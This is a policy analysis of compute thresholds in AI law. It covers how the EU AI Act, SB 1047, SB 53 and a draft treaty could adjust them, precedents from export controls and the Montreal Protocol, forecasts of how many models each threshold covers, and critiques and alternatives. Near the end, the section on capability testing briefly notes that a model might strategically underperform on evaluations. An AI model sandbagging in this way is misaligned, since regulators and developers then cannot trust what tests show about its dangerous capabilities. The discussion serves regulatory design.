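The US Congress can give an agency broad power to set a technical threshold if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for failing this test only in 1935, and it kept the test when it upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme in 2025. A clause like SB 1047's, which tied the threshold to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, would probably be specific enough in a federal law. But the Court has also required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic importance, so drafters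 who want to let an agency lower the threshold by a large amount would be wise to say so in the law.

The EU and US differ more in how legislators can block a change. In the EU, a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In the US, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an agency's decision by a vote in one chamber. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. It can therefore either delegate the power to change the threshold and accept that a particular change will be hard to block, or require its own approval for each change, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does.

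### Notice, and models already trained

Delay also gives developers time to prepare. If the EU planned to cut its threshold to 10^24 operations, a company planning a run of 5 × 10^24 there would learn of the change from the draft act. On the usual timetable, that would be at least four months before the cut applied. The company could then budget for safety tests or choose a smaller run. It could also rush to finish the model before the cut applied, but that would not help if the new threshold covered existing models.

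The AI Act's presumption appears to depend on how much compute a developer used for training, whatever the date, and Article 51 makes no exception for older models in the Future of Life Institute's copy. A lower threshold would therefore cover many more models at once. Going by mid-2025 counts from Scher and colleagues and Epoch AI, a tenfold cut would have added roughly 20 to 70 models even then. The Commission could soften the effect by delaying the new threshold's start date. The original Act similarly gave providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply.

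SB 1047 would have been harder to apply to existing models. Some of its duties, such as writing a safety protocol, applied before training began, so developers could not have met them for a finished model. Others, such as yearly audits, continued after training, and AGORA's copy of the bill contains no exemption for models that became covered later. On a natural reading, developers would have owed only the continuing duties for an old model. The bill did not settle what a developer should do if the threshold fell during a training run.

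SB 53's definitions also cover past training, because they include anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If the threshold fell to 10^25 operations, a company that had once trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer that day. The burden would be modest at first, because the publication duty applies when a company releases a new frontier model.

The draft agreement would let finished models stay in use, but a government that found a training run above the new limit would have to halt and report it, and the run could resume only with the Technical Body's approval. A developer that had obtained written approval for a run of 5 × 10^23 operations could lose months of work if the limit dropped to 10^23. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a harsher arms control agreement that made naval powers scrap dozens of existing warships.

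### The precedent of computer export limits

In the 1990s, the US had a fixed computing limit that technology kept overtaking. Exporters needed a license to sell computers faster than the limit to countries such as China, Russia and India. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in these countries and 2,000 for military ones.

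Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised the civilian limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and finally 190,000 MTOPS. The final limit was 27 times the one in force before the first increase, and the changes came seven and a half months apart on average. They never lowered the limit in that period. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to modern machines.

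Congress slowed part of this process. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the same countries. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Officials can revise a technical limit more than once a year, even when they must notify the legislature. But the officials who did this were under pressure only to raise limits. As ordinary computers became faster, a fixed limit covered more everyday products, and manufacturers that were losing sales had a strong reason to ask for a higher one. No company loses sales because an AI threshold is too high, so officials who want to lower one should expect less help from industry.

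In export law, the stricter limit stayed in force while Congress considered an increase. A waiting period before lowering an AI threshold would instead keep the looser limit in force, weakening a law that aims to cover a fixed level of capability. Drafters could require a wait only for increases and let reductions take effect sooner.

### The precedent of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast route for tightening its limits. Its parties can adjust the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the adjustment binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

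The parties first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice of it. The process therefore takes at least about a year, which is no faster than an ordinary EU delegated act.

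The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure has worked well. The parties adopted six sets of adjustments between 1990 and 2007, mostly to speed up reductions. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 required a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. The parties have made these decisions by consensus, although the possibility of a vote probably encouraged reluctant countries to compromise. The draft AI agreement gives the United States and China no such incentive, since either can veto a change.

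The comparison is imperfect because tightening the Protocol became easier as manufacturers developed substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas lowering a compute threshold becomes harder as each cut brings smaller and more numerous computers under the rules. The Protocol's fast route also covers only changes to existing limits. If an AI treaty followed the same model, its parties could quickly lower the compute threshold but would have to ratify any change that replaced compute with another measure.

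A treaty body's decision must also take effect in national law. Scher and colleagues note that Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Protocol. The amended Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out when the parties tighten theirs. Without such a requirement, a decision may have little force in American courts. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce the parties' later decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, partly because treating them as law would raise doubts about delegating power to an international body. The Director-General's thirty-day cuts could face the same problem. For a new limit to bind American companies the next day, Congress would have to authorize a US agency in advance to put such cuts into effect.

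## Does more efficient training call for a lower threshold or a higher one?

If a law is meant to cover a known dangerous capability, more efficient training is a reason to lower its compute threshold. Efficiency is not in itself a reason to raise a threshold. The case for raising one rests mainly on larger training runs and cheaper chips, which push more models over a fixed threshold. Some critics think no adjustment can fix the weak link between compute and risk. Their objections are stronger against a law meant to cover a particular level of capability than against one meant to cover only the most advanced models.

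### The case for lowering

Suppose regulators know that a model trained with 10^26 operations can help an amateur build a biological weapon. As training becomes more efficient, an equally dangerous model takes fewer operations to train and more developers can afford to build one, so the threshold has to fall to keep covering such models.

Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the compute threshold should fall, because the main concern is risk. If software companies use AI to find and repair their own security flaws, for example, a model with a given hacking ability can do less harm, and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. The limit holds only if society does not become more vulnerable. If attackers became more numerous or more willing to use AI, models below the original level of capability could also become a concern, and the threshold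 might have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

### The case for raising

Regulators often do not yet know which capabilities to fear. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in Transformer, discusses risks of this kind, which no existing model poses but a future one might. It suggests setting the threshold between the compute used for one generation of models and the compute expected for the next. Developers would test every model above it for dangerous capabilities, and regulators would raise it if the tests found none. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that a regulator who sets a threshold out of caution, without evidence that the models above it are dangerous, should expect to raise it as understanding improves.

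Efficiency gains, however, limit how long a reassuring test result stays useful. Suppose tests show that current models trained with up to 10^26 operations are harmless, and the regulator raises the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. If efficiency triples each year, then a year later a run just below the new threshold will produce a model that would have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations at the time of the tests, beyond anything the regulator tested. The old results will then cover only runs below 3.3 × 10^25, and after about 2.1 years they will cover only runs below the original threshold of 10^25. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the tests would stop justifying any of the increase within a year. A regulator who raises a threshold because of test results therefore has to keep testing new models trained below it or lower the threshold again.

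If testers found a model that could do serious harm, the aim of the law would change. The regulator would have a specific capability to track, and the argument for lowering the threshold would apply from then on. The Transformer article deliberately doesn't say what should happen to the threshold in the long term, because it deals only with detecting dangerous capabilities when they first appear.

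Falling costs are the other reason to raise a threshold. As chips become cheaper, startups and universities can afford runs above a fixed number, and the regulator has more models to oversee. Heim and Koessler accept this as a possible reason but point out that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare small developers accepts more risk, because cheaper chips do not make a model trained with a given number of operations any safer.

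They add that better algorithms can also be a reason to raise the threshold, since more developers can then reach a given capability, and they describe the result as a dilemma for regulators. But better algorithms do not push any developer over a fixed compute threshold. They increase the burden on small developers only if the regulator lowers the threshold to keep up, so this is an argument against lowering it, not for raising it.

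### How one advance supports both arguments

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) sets out in full the model behind the access and performance effects described earlier. It defines efficiency as the performance that a given sum of money buys, so cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise it. It follows three groups: large investors who try to advance the frontier, companies with smaller but still substantial budgets, and individuals or academics who can afford little compute. It assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that all three benefit equally from new methods, and that each can use only the models it trains itself.

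The next table applies the algorithmic part of this model to three developers, who always train with 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations respectively. Efficiency triples each year, and a dangerous capability, X, initially takes 10^26 operations to train.

| Time | Operations needed for X | Developers who can reach X | What a run of 10^26 is worth in the original operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | The largest | 10^26 |
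| 2.1 years | 10^25 | The largest and the middle one | 10^27 |
| 4.2 years | 10^24 | All three | 10^28 |

The second and third columns show the access effect. A law aimed at X needs a threshold that falls with the number of operations X requires. The last column shows the performance effect, in which the largest developer is always the first to reach new capabilities. A threshold just below 10^26 would cover that developer at all three dates, so efficiency gains alone are no reason to move the threshold of a law aimed at the frontier. That threshold has to rise because the largest developers also increase their spending. The basic model doesn't include this growth in spending, but Pilz and colleagues note that these developers have increased their spending much faster than others.

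Cheaper chips would eventually bring the middle developer over a fixed threshold, but long after it had reached capability X. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two years, a developer that starts at 10^25 operations needs about 6.6 years to reach 10^26 on the same budget. With both cheaper chips and better algorithms, it reaches X in about 1.6 years. For the five years in between, it could train models with capability X that the law would not cover.

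Pilz and colleagues want governments to scrutinise the largest developers and to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it, but they do not say which way a threshold should move. Heim and Pilz expect that this period will usually be short. A frontier threshold can therefore also help people who worry mainly about capabilities spreading later, because they can learn from the largest developers' reports which capabilities to prepare for.

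The largest developers may lose their lead if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them. If a dangerous ability had a similar ceiling, the largest runs would soon provide no new information about it while smaller developers kept catching up, which would strengthen the case for lowering the threshold. Secret methods have the opposite effect. If the leading companies keep their best techniques to themselves, others reach X later than the table suggests, and a threshold based on the leaders' efficiency would fall too early for everyone else.

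### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning offer the most detailed published evidence on the burden of leaving a threshold unchanged. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This figure averages two estimates, 3.4-fold from a forecast of chip supply and use and 6.3-fold from past growth in training compute, with the first weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

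They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, assuming that each year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of all training compute. They also assumed that developers would continue to devote about ten times as much compute in total to models in one size class as to models a tenth as large, as developers did between 2017 and 2023. A thousand simulations gave the following median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of numbers are running totals, and the last counts only that year's new models.

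| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The pattern follows from the way they divide the compute. If models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total, each size class contains about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run always covers one such class. A fixed threshold covers more classes each year as the largest run grows. If L is the largest run and T the threshold, then roughly:

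new models covered in a year = 15 × log10(L / T)

Because L is growing about fourfold a year, this number should rise by about nine each year. The median forecasts for models above 10^25 FLOP imply 22 new ones in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how many more models a falling threshold would cover. A threshold that started at 10^25 at the end of 2024 and fell threefold each year would be about 2 × 10^23 in the middle of 2028. It would cover about 73 new models that year instead of 48. The actual difference would be larger, because the forecast relies on a database of notable models, which omits many smaller ones. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 operations by May 2025, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

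The forecast held up reasonably well through mid-2025, the date of the last available count. Epoch AI had by then counted 33 models above 10^25, which was already within the forecast's interval for the end of that year. Only two models had estimates above 10^26, one short of the bottom of the interval for that level, but half the year remained and some models had no estimate. There appears to be no public count for 2026, so nobody can yet check the forecast of 77 models above 10^25 for the end of this year.

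Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. This test is weaker than it sounds, because they built the model using data from the same years.

Epoch AI similarly projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. The agreement between the two forecasts adds only limited support because both draw on the same database. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds.

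A count of models may exaggerate the burden, because one company can produce several models. Twelve developers produced the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them, so a forecast of 165 models does not mean that 165 companies would have new duties. A company can also write one safety policy and secure one set of data centres for all its models, though its testing and reporting costs rise with each model.

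A relative threshold would cover far fewer models. Grok-3, the largest model on the list, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, and only six of the 25 models with estimates took at least a tenth as much. A threshold set at that fraction would have dropped GPT-4o from coverage, although it had been among the most advanced models of 2024. That suits a law aimed at the frontier, but it would be a mistake if GPT-4o had a capability that regulators considered dangerous.

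### Can any adjustment make compute a good measure?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that existing thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She notes that Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

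These comparisons measure models by parameters instead of training operations, and a small model trained on a lot of data can take as many operations as a large one. They are still good evidence that a fixed compute threshold stops matching a fixed level of capability. They are weaker evidence against a law meant to cover only the most advanced models. According to Transformer, the frontier language models up to 2024 had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat larger ones.

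Hooker also points to improvements, such as distillation, that a count of training operations largely misses. A student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so it is unlikely to be the first model with a new dangerous capability. If the teacher was above the threshold, a law meant to give early warning has already covered the teacher, but a law meant to cover every model with that capability misses the student. As with SB 53, counting the teacher's compute would usually be a better remedy than lowering the threshold.

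Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. A model can reason step by step before it answers, produce many answers and select the best, or look up documents. None of this adds to the training total. Hooker cites an estimate that some of these techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If efficiency triples each year, that gain equals 1.5 to 2.7 years of progress.

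If legislators know the size of a gain, they can allow for it by setting the threshold lower from the start. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten. But users can also use more computation on a model long after its release, which a count made during training cannot include. In 2024, Heim and Koessler did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. Developers have since put much more effort into reasoning, so a tenfold margin looks less safe now.

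Hooker's most basic objection is that nobody can predict how much compute will produce a given danger. Training the protein model xTrimoPGLM, for example, used about six times the compute of the 2023 US order's threshold for biological models, without creating an obviously greater risk. An update clause that follows only efficiency cannot correct a badly set threshold. If the first threshold is ten times too high, lowering it at exactly the right rate keeps it ten times too high. To correct it, officials also need evidence about what models near the threshold can do.

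Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already try to do because compute is expensive. US banking rules, by contrast, become stricter as a bank grows, and most companies want to grow. Ball also describes how the Japanese company Sakana AI combined existing open models into a better one with very little additional compute.

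The incentive matters most for developers close to the threshold. Using less compute normally means accepting a weaker model, which a leading company is unlikely to do just to avoid writing a report. It might do so to avoid a costly audit, and would certainly do so if training above the threshold were banned. The objection is therefore stronger against laws that impose heavy duties.

Ball thought that raising the threshold with the frontier would do little for safety, because smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. He also thought that leaving it at 10^26 would eventually subject much of the industry to regulation. He did not consider lowering it. His argument against raising the threshold is sound if the aim is to contain a fixed capability, but less convincing if the aim is early warning, since the warning comes before the capability spreads. He also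 doubted that rules for the largest companies would add much, because those companies already tested their models seriously. Heim and Koessler give a reason to regulate them anyway, which is that governments may want to verify what the companies say about their own models.

Supporters of thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter for deciding which models need testing. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of carrying out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to do some testing, but can afterward drop any precautions that proved unnecessary.

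This reply works better against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models than against the complaint that they cover too few. Regulators can release a harmless model from further duties after testing it, but they won't catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because it isn't tested. If the first stage requires little work, a regulator who worries about missing dangerous models should set the threshold low and reserve the more burdensome duties for models that do badly in tests.

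The Transformer article adds that abandoning thresholds would hurt the startups that critics want to protect. Without a filter, every new model would need dangerous-capability tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. That is a strong argument against testing every model, but neither Hooker nor Ball proposed that. Hooker wanted a better filter, while Ball preferred existing law, voluntary standards and guidance on testing, and would have let reporting requirements continue for the largest runs.

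### Alternatives to changing the number

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, and examine the top 5% to 10%. The EU similarly measures poverty by comparing incomes with the median instead of a fixed sum.

Epoch AI's median projection is 162 notable models in 2030, so regulators would examine 8 to 16 of them, a manageable and predictable number. That number would stay about the same however many of the models were dangerous, so the rule suits the frontier-relative aim but not the fixed-capability aim. The number would, however, depend on which models regulators ranked, since adding hundreds of minor ones would put more models in the top 5%.

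Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could instead impose lighter duties on less risky models, which a law can do with several tiers. By their median forecasts for the end of 2028, a law with tiers at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 would place 27 models under the strictest duties, 54 under intermediate ones and 84 under the lightest. Under the same law, regulators could then lower the bottom threshold as efficiency improved and raise the top one as runs grew. The lightest duties would have to stay cheap to comply with, because the bottom tier would cover more and more small developers.

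Designating models by capability, as the European Commission can do, is the most direct way to pursue the fixed-capability aim, but capability is hard to test reliably. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's results, and that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could choose favourable tests or train its model to do badly, and a model might even underperform strategically. Heim and Koessler also advise against writing effective compute into law for now, partly because a company might have to reveal how efficient its methods are.

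A law can also combine a compute threshold with a capability test, as the early versions of SB 1047 did. The Transformer article describes this as "a bit of a fudge" but acceptable in such a fast-moving industry. Most developers would still know early on, from the compute threshold, whether the law covers them.

The number of users is another possible trigger. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar rule for AI would cover the models whose failures could affect the most people. But it would miss a little-used model that helps one group build a weapon, and nobody can count a model's users before its release.

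Rules aimed at companies, like those in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, can cover a leading developer's efficient models without changing the compute threshold. This works well while a few large developers produce the most advanced models. It does not address the access effect, because the developers who gain access to an older capability are mostly smaller companies that never crossed the threshold.

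Pilz and colleagues look beyond model training to what governments could do once a dangerous capability has spread to developers with very little compute. Governments could control certain laboratory equipment, pay leading AI developers to build defensive tools, or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures could reduce the harm from a model however little compute its developer used to train it.
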